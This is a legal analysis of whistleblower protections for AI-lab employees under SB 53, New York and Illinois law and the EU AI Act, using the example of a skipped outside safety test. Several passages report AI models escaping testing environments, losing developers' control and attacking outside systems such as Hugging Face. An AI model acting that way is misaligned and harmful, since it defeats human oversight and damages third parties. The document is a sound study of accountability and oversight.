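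A developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It does not need the state's permission, and the act does not stop it from weakening a promise. Once the developer has published a version that drops the outside test, an engineer who reports that the next model did not undergo that test is no longer reporting a violation of the framework.

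A developer has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, so the published version can be out of date. Suppose the developer's safety committee drops the outside test on Monday, gives the staff access to the model on Tuesday, and publishes the new framework three weeks later. The developer would argue that it complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. The engineer would answer that it had to comply with the version on its website, which still promised the test. The act does not settle this. But she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer was violating the law, and the published version gave her that if she made her report during those three weeks and knew nothing of the change.

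A developer can also limit the duty by keeping two documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back", in the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, of its commitments to pause development. If only the compliance framework binds the company, an employee who reports a departure from the voluntary policy may fall into the gap in protection that the advocates describe. She could argue that the voluntary policy also fits the act's broad definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic could answer that the act requires it to comply only with the framework it published to satisfy the act. Even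 if Anthropic is right, the act bars it from misleading the public about whether it follows the voluntary policy, because that would be a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The ban on false statements exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose an executive announces that the outside test is complete because the launch team wrongly told her so. If she had no reason to doubt them, the developer has probably not violated the ban. But the duty to comply with the framework has no similar exception, so skipping the test would still be a violation. The engineer therefore does better to report the skipped test than the inaccurate announcement.

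### Smaller developers, contractors and federal contracts

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to publish a framework. If it publishes one and breaks it, the breach alone does not violate SB 53. Its employees could still report a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, such as a claim on its website that outsiders test every model. The statement would violate the law even though the act's penalties apply only to large developers, and section 1102.5 does not require that the state be able to fine anyone for the violation. A company that has never started training a model above the computing threshold has no duties under the act.

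Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so it is hard to say exactly which ones qualify. On January 26, 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. CalMatters (2025) had also named Google. LawAI's list now looks incomplete. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and the revenue test includes affiliates, so xAI very probably counts as large. Anthropic published its compliance framework because it expected the act to apply. Google has enough revenue and makes some of the strongest models available. It could hardly have trained them below the computing threshold, which covers fine-tuning and later training as well as the original run. Meta and Nvidia also have enough revenue, but it is less certain that they have trained a large enough model.

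The list may change again. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passed $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer only in 2027. California's Department of Technology must also recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027.

Contractors have no protection under either section. This is a serious gap for the skipped test, because the evaluator's own staff are the people most certain that it never had access to the model. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the amendments left out auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee. That would not help someone at an independent testing company. LawAI also notes that the Labor Code covers only people whose employment falls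 under California law, so a colleague in London who discovers the same omission may have to rely on other laws.

A contract with the federal government can also override the act, but only if the two "strictly" conflict. A contract that requires outside testing, or doesn't mention it, creates no conflict. If an agency bought a classified version of a model under a contract that forbade the developer to show it to outsiders, the developer could not keep both the contract and its promise of outside testing. The act would then not hold the developer to that promise for the classified version, but the developer would still have to follow the rest of its framework.

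Federal law is a larger threat to this protection. The act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, an order President Trump signed in December 2025 told the U.S. Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. If a court struck down the framework duty, the engineer would lose the violation that her protection under section 1102.5 depends on.

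### Can a pledge between companies become part of the duty?

SB 53 does not mention pledges between companies, but the first of the ten subjects in a framework is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A pledge signed by most of the leading developers is at least evidence of what the industry considers good practice. The White House Accord is a plausible example because in it six competitors agreed to hire outside auditors.

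This wording gives the engineer little help, though, because the act requires the developer only to describe its approach to such practices, not to adopt them. A developer that says it "considers" industry practices when updating its framework has described an approach, and it can then ignore a particular pledge without violating the act. If the framework doesn't address the subject at all, an employee could report the framework as deficient, but that would be a different violation from breaking the pledge.

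The result changes if the developer copies the pledge into its framework or says there that it will follow the pledge. The developer must comply with its framework, so an employee could then report a breach of the pledge in the same way as the skipped test. This could soon matter for the Accord, whose signatories are due to announce roadmaps for their technical controls by the end of December 2026. An employee would be in a stronger position if her company put its roadmap in its SB 53 framework rather than in a press release.

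A pledge can also lead a developer to violate the ban on false statements. Breaking an honest promise does not make it a false statement. But if the developer skips the outside test and then signs a joint statement that all members have their models tested by outsiders, it has made a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk. The ban applies to every frontier developer, so it would also cover a smaller signatory with no framework duty. If a trade association makes the claim alone, the employee has a harder argument, because she must show that it was also her employer's statement.

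Many inter-company promises would fall outside both provisions. For example, a Frontier Model Forum member that finds a vulnerability and doesn't tell the others may have broken their information-sharing agreement. But an employee who reports this can't point to an SB 53 violation unless the company's framework promised to share such information or the company later made a misleading claim about sharing it.

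### What the Attorney General has done

The Midas Project's allegation did not lead to any announced case. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. By September Attorney General Rob Bonta was saying openly that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). At the end of that month he served a subpoena on OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

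On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing even when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had identified.

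This is close to the engineer's complaint, since it concerns a developer that did not do what it had assured people it was doing. But the complaint's caption lists California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. No public penalty case appears to have been brought under SB 53 by early December 2026, so no court has ruled on how closely a developer must follow its framework.

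The Hugging Face attack shows one reason SB 53 can be hard to use. The attack did not trigger the act's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The allegation about internal policies is also hard to bring under SB 53, because the act requires a developer to follow its published framework, not every internal rule. But the framework must address the risks of internal use, so an employee who knew that OpenAI had departed from that part could have reported a violation even though the attack itself was not a reportable incident.

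In August 2026 OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 before it became law, asked California to extend the act by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules might be necessary but would burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI. Each duty that California adds to SB 53 would also expand what employees may report, without any change to whistleblower law, because section 1102.5 covers violations of any statute.

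From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymized information about the reports his office has reviewed from covered employees, which should provide some evidence of how employees use the act. The annual report does not have to include reports from anyone else, so if the engineer is not a covered employee and reports the skipped test under section 1102.5, her case may not appear.

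## State laws outside California that protect reports of danger

An engineer in New York or Illinois may not have to show that skipping the outside test broke any law. Both states protect private employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. SB 53 also protects reports of danger, but only for catastrophic risks and only for employees in certain jobs. Both states have also passed frontier AI laws modeled on SB 53, and those laws start to take effect in January 2027. Until then, an employee in either state relies mainly on the state's general whistleblower law.

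### New York Labor Law 740

For most of its history, New York's section 740 protected very few people. The version enacted in 1984 protected employees only if they reported a violation of law that also endangered the public or amounted to health care fraud, according to Proskauer's *New York’s Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* (2021). The state's highest court held in *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996) that employees who reasonably believed there was a violation were not protected unless one had actually occurred.

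Since January 26, 2022, New York Labor Law Section 740 has treated violations of law and danger to the public as separate grounds for protection. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025) reproduces the text. An employee may report, or refuse to take part in, a practice that she reasonably believes either violates a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law protects her even if reporting such problems is part of her job.

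Section 740 covers former employees, so a developer may not sabotage an engineer's next job because of her report. It also covers individual contractors who are not employers themselves. A freelance red-teamer whom the developer hires directly would qualify, though she would not in California. An employee of an outside testing company has less protection, because section 740 protects reports about a practice "of the employer", and her employer is the testing company, not the developer.

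An employee who tells only her supervisor has nothing more to do. Before she goes to a public body, which includes regulators, courts and members of Congress, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. California has no such rule. There are five exceptions:

- the danger to the public is imminent and serious;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence;
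- the practice could endanger a minor;
- she reasonably believes that someone would suffer physical harm if she told the supervisor;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

The last exception applies to the skipped test if her own manager decided to skip it and plainly doesn't intend to run it later. If she only assumes that management knows, she would be safer sending an email first.

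Section 740 defines "law, rule or regulation" to include executive orders and the orders of courts and agencies. The White House Accord is none of these, so breaking it does not violate a "law, rule or regulation" even though the President announced it. The definition also covers any "federal, state or local statute" and isn't limited to New York's statutes. An engineer in Manhattan could therefore argue today that she reported a violation of California's SB 53.

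### The Illinois Whistleblower Act

State law usually protects a report only if it concerns a legal violation. Sayidali and colleagues named New York as the one exception, but Illinois and Maine are exceptions too. Since January 1, 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act, as amended by the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, has protected reports of a practice that "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Maine protects reports of conditions that put any individual's health or safety at risk. Colorado considered a law specifically for AI workers who report public safety risks, but the bill stalled after a committee approved it in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025).

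The Illinois act protects employees more than New York's in several ways. An employee needs only a "good faith belief" in the danger, whereas the old Illinois text required reasonable cause. An honest but poorly grounded fear may qualify, although a court could treat the lack of grounds as a sign that she didn't hold the belief. She may report to a government agency without telling her employer first. Because the act mentions danger to employees, it also protects reports about a model that threatens only the people working with it.

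The employee may also report to a supervisor at an organization that has a contract with her employer, if the supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. This wording might cover an engineer who tells a manager at the outside evaluator that the developer launched the model without the test.

New York protects more refusals than Illinois, which protects an employee who refuses to take part in something only if she believes it would violate a law or regulation. If she refused to switch on staff access because she thought the model was dangerous, she would have a claim under New York's section 740 but probably not under the Illinois act.

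Illinois counts a contractor as an employee unless the company can show that she works free of its control, that her work is outside its usual business or its premises, and that she has an independent trade. A red-teamer who works under the developer's direction would probably count as an employee.

### The RAISE Act and the Illinois frontier AI law

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template. The thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk are nearly identical, but the dates and the whistleblower provisions differ.

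| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer must follow its own framework from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower section in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes, from January 1, 2027 |
| General whistleblower law covers danger without a violation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit of compliance | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |

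New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed an amendment rewriting it on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, as California's SB 53 does. The developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while SB 53 requires a description only of how it "approaches" each one. A vague framework may therefore be less likely to satisfy the New York law. The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. In the skipped-test case, the company would meet this condition by giving its whole staff access to the model if some of them used it in a New York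 office.

New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that protected reports of a "substantial risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed a section covering employees, contractors and corporate officers.

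Section 740 makes up for part of this loss. Because the RAISE Act is a state statute, anyone covered by section 740, including former employees and individual contractors, may report a broken framework as a violation of law from January 2027. New York employees still lack the anonymous internal channel that California and Illinois require, along with its monthly updates on the company's investigation.

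The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to follow a framework starts a year later. An Illinois engineer who reports the skipped test during 2027 can't rely on that duty. She could still report a misleading public statement about the test, because the ban on such statements takes effect with the act.

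The act's whistleblower section closely follows SB 53's and protects the same narrow group of employees. It also protects their reports to the state agency that receives developers' incident reports, which SB 53's section does not. For everyone else, the act adds a sentence to the Illinois Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new law. METR notes that the sentence doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may protect disclosures to the press or the public.

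However, that sentence may not protect an employee who is mistaken about the violation. It refers to disclosing a violation, while the act's other provisions protect a good-faith belief that the employer is violating the law. A developer could argue that the violation must be real, as New York's court held about the old section 740. An employee who reports to a government agency or a supervisor avoids this problem, because the older provisions clearly protect her belief.

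Illinois law also gives the state a way to learn of a skipped test without a whistleblower. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with its framework duties. METR notes that the audit covers procedure, not whether the models are safe. A skipped test is a procedural failure, so a competent auditor should notice it, and the audit would make an engineer's report easier to check.

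John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Employees in New York and Illinois can still rely on the danger tests when a developer's framework doesn't address a risk.

### Dismissal against public policy

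If no whistleblower statute covers an employee, they may still be able to bring a public-policy claim, which most states recognize under the common law (the rules judges have developed through their decisions). In an early case, *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), a California man said his union employer had fired him for refusing to lie under oath.

Courts usually require a policy found in enacted law because almost any dismissed worker can describe her complaint as a matter of public concern, and judges are reluctant to decide which concerns are important enough. Employers also need to know in advance which dismissals are unlawful. The California Supreme Court gave both reasons in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992).

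Two cases show how much it matters whether an employee can identify a clear public policy in the law. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said that his employer had fired him for objecting when it shipped aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation regulations supplied the policy. In *Turner v. Memorial Medical Center* (2009), a hospital fired a respiratory therapist after he told a surveyor from a private accreditation body that the hospital was not updating patients' charts as promptly as the body's standard required. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected his claim because he had not identified such a policy, and "patient safety" was too general.

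The engineer's report of a broken voluntary promise looks more like *Turner*, because an industry pledge or the White House Accord, like the accreditation standard, is something that sensible people in the field agreed to do. Once a statute requires the developer to follow its framework, her case looks more like *Green*.

New York doesn't recognize the general claim. Its highest court refused to create it in *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983) and left the matter to the legislature, which passed section 740 the next year. Texas recognizes only a narrow version, for an employee fired solely because she refused to commit a crime. It would not cover an engineer in Austin who reported the skipped test but had not refused to commit a crime.

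### Remote and transferred employees

AI companies often have their headquarters in one state and staff in several others. When deciding which state's law applies, courts usually start with the state where the employee ordinarily works. But each state's whistleblower statute has its own geographic limits, which do not always match that approach.

The Illinois act defines an employer as an organization with at least one employee in Illinois. A developer with a small Chicago office qualifies, but the act may not protect its staff in Seattle, because Illinois courts presume that a statute doesn't apply to events outside the state unless the legislature clearly said so. An engineer who lives and works in Seattle would need a stronger connection to Illinois, such as a job based in the Chicago office.

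Section 740 lets an employee sue in the county where the retaliation happened, where she lives, or where the employer has its principal place of business. These rules determine which New York court she can use, but not whether the law covers someone who works outside the state. In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), a man who worked in Atlanta sued for discrimination because managers in New York had decided to fire him. New York's highest court held that the state's discrimination law did not cover him because he had not felt the impact of the decision in New York. If courts treat section 740 the same way, it would not cover a remote engineer in Texas whose only connection to New York is a manager in Manhattan.

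A contract clause that chooses one state's law may not give an employee that state's whistleblower protections, because such clauses often cover only disputes about the contract itself. Nor can such a clause easily take protection away from Californians. California lets most employees who live and work there cancel a clause that would deprive them of California law in a dispute that arises there.

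State-law claims are harder when the employer has transferred the employee to another state. Suppose the engineer reports the skipped test in New York, and the developer moves her to Texas a month later and then fires her there. The developer would argue that a Texas employee has no claim under New York law. She would do better to challenge the transfer as well as the dismissal, because the transfer happened while she worked in New York and may itself have been retaliation.

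### An untested model and the danger test

No reported decision appears to have applied either state's danger test to an AI model. New York's older cases are of limited use because many involved misconduct that threatened nobody's safety. In *Starikov v. CEVA Freight, LLC* (Counsel Stack), the court rejected a claim about a freight company that allegedly lacked a valid customs broker's license. Another decision (Leagle) rejected a claim about an employer that did not check workers' immigration status. An untested AI model is closer to what the danger tests cover because it could hurt people.

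Federal courts have more relevant experience, because the federal whistleblower law for government employees uses nearly the same words. Sayidali and colleagues note that those courts have not required a catastrophe. LawAI likewise reads New York's test as covering significant harm to even one person. But the danger must be more than a guess. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be.

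Two federal cases about missing precautions came out differently. A prison psychologist who warned about inadequate arrangements for watching suicidal inmates lost in *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999) because the court thought the danger too speculative. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, told a newspaper that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents had increased. When her case returned to the appeals court in 2010, the court held that her statement, which identified both a missing precaution and harm that had followed, was a protected report of danger.

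The engineer can point only to the missing precaution. The possible harm is severe and could come soon, since the staff already have access, but she doesn't know how likely it is, which the test was meant to find out. The developer would add that it ran its own tests and that no customer can use the model. She could answer that other models have escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. That makes her fear more reasonable, but it isn't evidence about this model. If she knows only that the evaluator never had access, she would probably fail to meet New York's standard, and her chances in Illinois would depend on how much weight a court gives to her good faith.

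The result could change if internal trials showed that the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities, and the developer then connected it to the internet without the outside check of its safeguards. She could then describe who might be harmed and how. The developer's own framework might also help her if it says that a model with those abilities is unsafe without such a check. She should include these facts in her report, because if she writes only "we skipped the evaluation", she describes a broken promise and leaves the reader to guess at the danger.

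A danger test is also most useful when an employee reports alarming behavior discovered in testing. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that a company that discovers such behavior may have no clear duty to tell the public. The employee may have no violation to cite, but she has much better evidence of danger than the engineer does.

Some broken pledges between companies could meet the legal standard more easily than the skipped test does. Suppose a developer finds a method that makes several companies' models give detailed help with a biological weapon, and breaks its promise to warn the others. Breaking the promise may be legal, but the danger is known and severe, and it continues as long as the developer keeps quiet. An employee in New York or Illinois who reported this to a government agency would have a strong argument for protection,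 though in New York she would first have to tell a supervisor or qualify for one of the exceptions.

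## The EU Whistleblower Directive applied to the AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers far more people than the laws of California, New York or Illinois, and an employer that dismisses someone after a report has to justify the dismissal. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, even if it describes a danger to the public, which can be enough in New York. An engineer in the developer's Dublin office would therefore need to connect the promise of outside testing to the developer's duties under the AI Act.

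### How the AI Act brings in the Directive

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU legislation in certain areas, and its annex lists most of the acts concerned. It dates from 2019, five years before the AI Act, so the original annex did not list the Act. Article 87 of the AI Act therefore provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*).

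*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act days before this protection began, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now start in December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products start in August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments did not defer the duties on general-purpose AI models and left all dates they did not address unchanged, so the date for Article 87 stood. An employee who finds a flawed hiring system today may still have fewer violations to report, because many of the rules it would break do not yet apply.

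The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Article 55 sets the strictest duties, for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, and it has no revenue test. Developers must evaluate these models (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is (text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

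### Who may report, and to whom

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also protects the staff of a company's contractors and suppliers, and lets them report on an organization they deal with through their work. The outside evaluator's staff, who have no protection in California, could therefore report that they never had access to the model.

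The Directive can also protect the testing company itself. It covers legal entities that a whistleblower works for, and the retaliation it prohibits includes canceling a contract for services. If the developer canceled the testing company's contract because one of the testing company's employees had gone to the authorities, that could count as retaliation.

The Directive protects a whistleblower only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. EU countries must penalize people who knowingly report false information.

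Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. The Directive encourages workers to use this channel first but does not require it, so the engineer could go straight to a national authority. New York law, by contrast, usually requires notifying a supervisor first. Reports to EU bodies get the same protection as reports to national authorities.

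The burden of proof gives the engineer a large advantage in a dispute. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The developer then has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". If it blamed her performance or a reorganization, it would have to produce evidence for that.

### Going public

The Directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. Usually the whistleblower must first report to an authority, with or without an internal report, and may go public only if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. In their guide to the Directive and the AI Act, Koivula and Koch describe an unanswered internal report as enough, but Article 15 also requires an external report.

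She may skip these steps if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it risks irreversible damage. She may also skip them if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would be unlikely to get the breach addressed, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

An engineer who told a newspaper about the skipped test the next day would probably not qualify. A missing test is weak evidence of imminent danger, as it is under the state danger tests. She might argue that the authorities would do nothing because they lack power over models in internal use. But if the AI Act does not cover such models, she may have no breach to disclose. Her case would be much stronger if she knew that the model had already tried to break into outside systems and that managers were deleting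 the logs.

### Conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules

The Directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful, or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the EU rules it covers. The second part of the definition could help an employee who reports a broken commitment, because a company that publishes a safety plan and ignores it seems to defeat the purpose of a law about safety.

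The wording is probably narrower than that. It draws on the EU Court of Justice's doctrine of abusive practices, in which a company obeys the letter of a rule to escape its purpose. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), an exporter sent starch products to Switzerland and straight back to collect an export subsidy. The court held that abuse requires both a result contrary to the rule's purpose and an intention to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining it.

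A broken promise fits this pattern only if the company is trying to get around an EU rule. If the developer fails to appoint the auditor it promised at the White House, it defeats the purpose of the Accord, which isn't EU law. The same is true if it breaks a pledge to share information with rival companies. But suppose the developer keeps a model nominally in testing, under the label "experimental", while thousands of employees use it to run the business, because a formal release would trigger a full risk assessment. An employee could report this as an attempt to defeat the purpose of Article 55, even if the label is technically correct.

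### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, is voluntary to sign, but signing has legal consequences. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign can show that they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code. The transparency and copyright chapters cover duties in Article 53, and the safety chapter covers duties in Article 55. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord but are not on the Commission's list.

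The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each signatory to write a safety framework, carry it out, and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The signatory must also review the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". A developer that skipped a test its framework required should have to record this at its next review.

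In the EU, unlike in California, a developer does not break the law merely by departing from its own framework. The Commission can fine a developer for infringing the AI Act, but not simply for breaking the Code. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and a departure is not conclusive evidence of an infringement either.

A broken commitment is strong evidence of an infringement if it leaves one of the Act's own duties unmet. A developer that releases a powerful model in Europe without any adversarial testing has infringed Article 55, whether or not it signed the Code. The evidence is weaker if the developer did something equally good instead, such as using a different evaluator of the same quality as the one named in its framework. The Act lets developers comply by "alternative adequate means" (recital 117, reproduced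 by Mishcon de Reya), but a developer that skipped a required test and did nothing in its place cannot rely on that provision.

If the framework went further than the Act requires, the departure is merely a broken promise. For example, a developer might promise to publish every evaluator's report in full and then publish only a summary. The Code commits signatories to implement the measures in their frameworks "as specified in the following paragraphs", so the developer could argue that the Code doesn't cover this promise either.

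The AI Act gives Code commitments some direct weight, because the Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. If the AI Office asked in such a request whether an outsider had tested the model and the developer falsely answered yes, the engineer could report that answer as an infringement without relying on the Code.

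The employee doesn't have to settle all of this before reporting, since she needs only reasonable grounds. The developer's signature on the Code helps her, because the developer has told the regulator that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code. The AI Office also seems to use the Code as a benchmark for companies that did not sign. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects developers either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way.

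### What the Code promises to staff

According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, the Code also expects developers to foster a healthy "risk culture", for example by committing not to retaliate against employees who take concerns about systemic risks to oversight authorities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists two more examples from the same measure: telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and publishing that policy.

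Unlike the Directive, this commitment covers concerns about risk, so an employee would not have to identify a breach of law. But the Code lists it as an example of good culture and gives a dismissed employee no right to sue. If a signatory fired someone for warning the AI Office about a serious but lawful risk, it would have departed from the Code, but the employee would have to look elsewhere for a remedy. The Directive's protection does not depend on the Code, so staff at Meta have it too.

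### Models that only employees use

The engineer's main difficulty is that the developer gave the untested model only to its own staff. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and an appendix generally requires independent evaluators to take part. Earlier in a model's life, the Code requires only lighter evaluations at points the developer chooses, such as when more users get access. So at the time of the internal launch, the developer's own framework required the outside test, but the Code did not.

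The AI Act may not apply before a model reaches the market, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before then. Koivula and Koch thought it unclear whether employees could report risks that arise only from internal deployment.

The engineer could answer that people who use a model every day to write contracts or handle customer complaints are not researching or testing it. The Act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use" in the EU. Recital 97 generally exempts models used only for internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so her argument is respectable but not certain to succeed.

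The Commission's first enforcement work has raised a closely related problem. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. By October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organizations during the summer (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Lawyers objected that the Act's research exemption excludes testing from its scope.

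Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. No public fine or finding of infringement appears to have followed by early December.

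This uncertainty is less of a problem for the engineer than for the Commission. The Commission must establish that the Act applies before it can fine the developer, while the engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it does. A court would struggle to call her belief unreasonable while the regulator is questioning companies about incidents in testing. She would be wise to write that the developer may have failed to assess a systemic risk under Article 55, because a report that mentions only a broken promise makes it easier for the developer to argue that she was not reporting a breach of EU law. If the developer later sells the model in Europe, still without an outside evaluation, it can no longer rely on the research exemption and her case is much stronger.

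### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission, people with a professional connection to a model developer can submit documents anonymously in any EU language and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The Commission also has a complaint tool open to the public, but employees who use it must identify themselves.

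Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reports that the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), three designated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which had advised the AI Office on the channel, called these protections promising but could not verify how they worked in practice.

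The AI Office's tool accepts some reports that the Directive does not cover. The Office invites information about possible infringements and about other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. An employee could use the tool to report a broken pledge between companies, and the Office might find the report useful. But if the pledge had no connection to EU law, the Directive would not protect her from dismissal. Her safety would depend on whether her employer could identify her, which may be easy if only five people knew about the breach.

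### National law and other EU rules

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which vary. All member states had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but a 2024 Commission report had found weaknesses in what some of them cover and how they protect people from retaliation. Some countries might also be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. If a national law lists the EU acts it covers and omits the AI Act, an employee cannot rely on the directive alone against a private employer, because the Court of Justice has held since *Marshall* (1986) that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on one. She could argue that Article 87 of the AI Act protects her anyway, because it is part of a regulation, which binds companies directly. No court appears to have decided whether that is enough to protect her.

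Other countries protect more than the Directive requires. France covers reports of a threat or harm to the general interest, and Ireland covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. Neither requires a breach of the AI Act. The Dublin engineer could therefore rely on Irish law as well, although she would have to show why an untested model was likely to endanger anyone.

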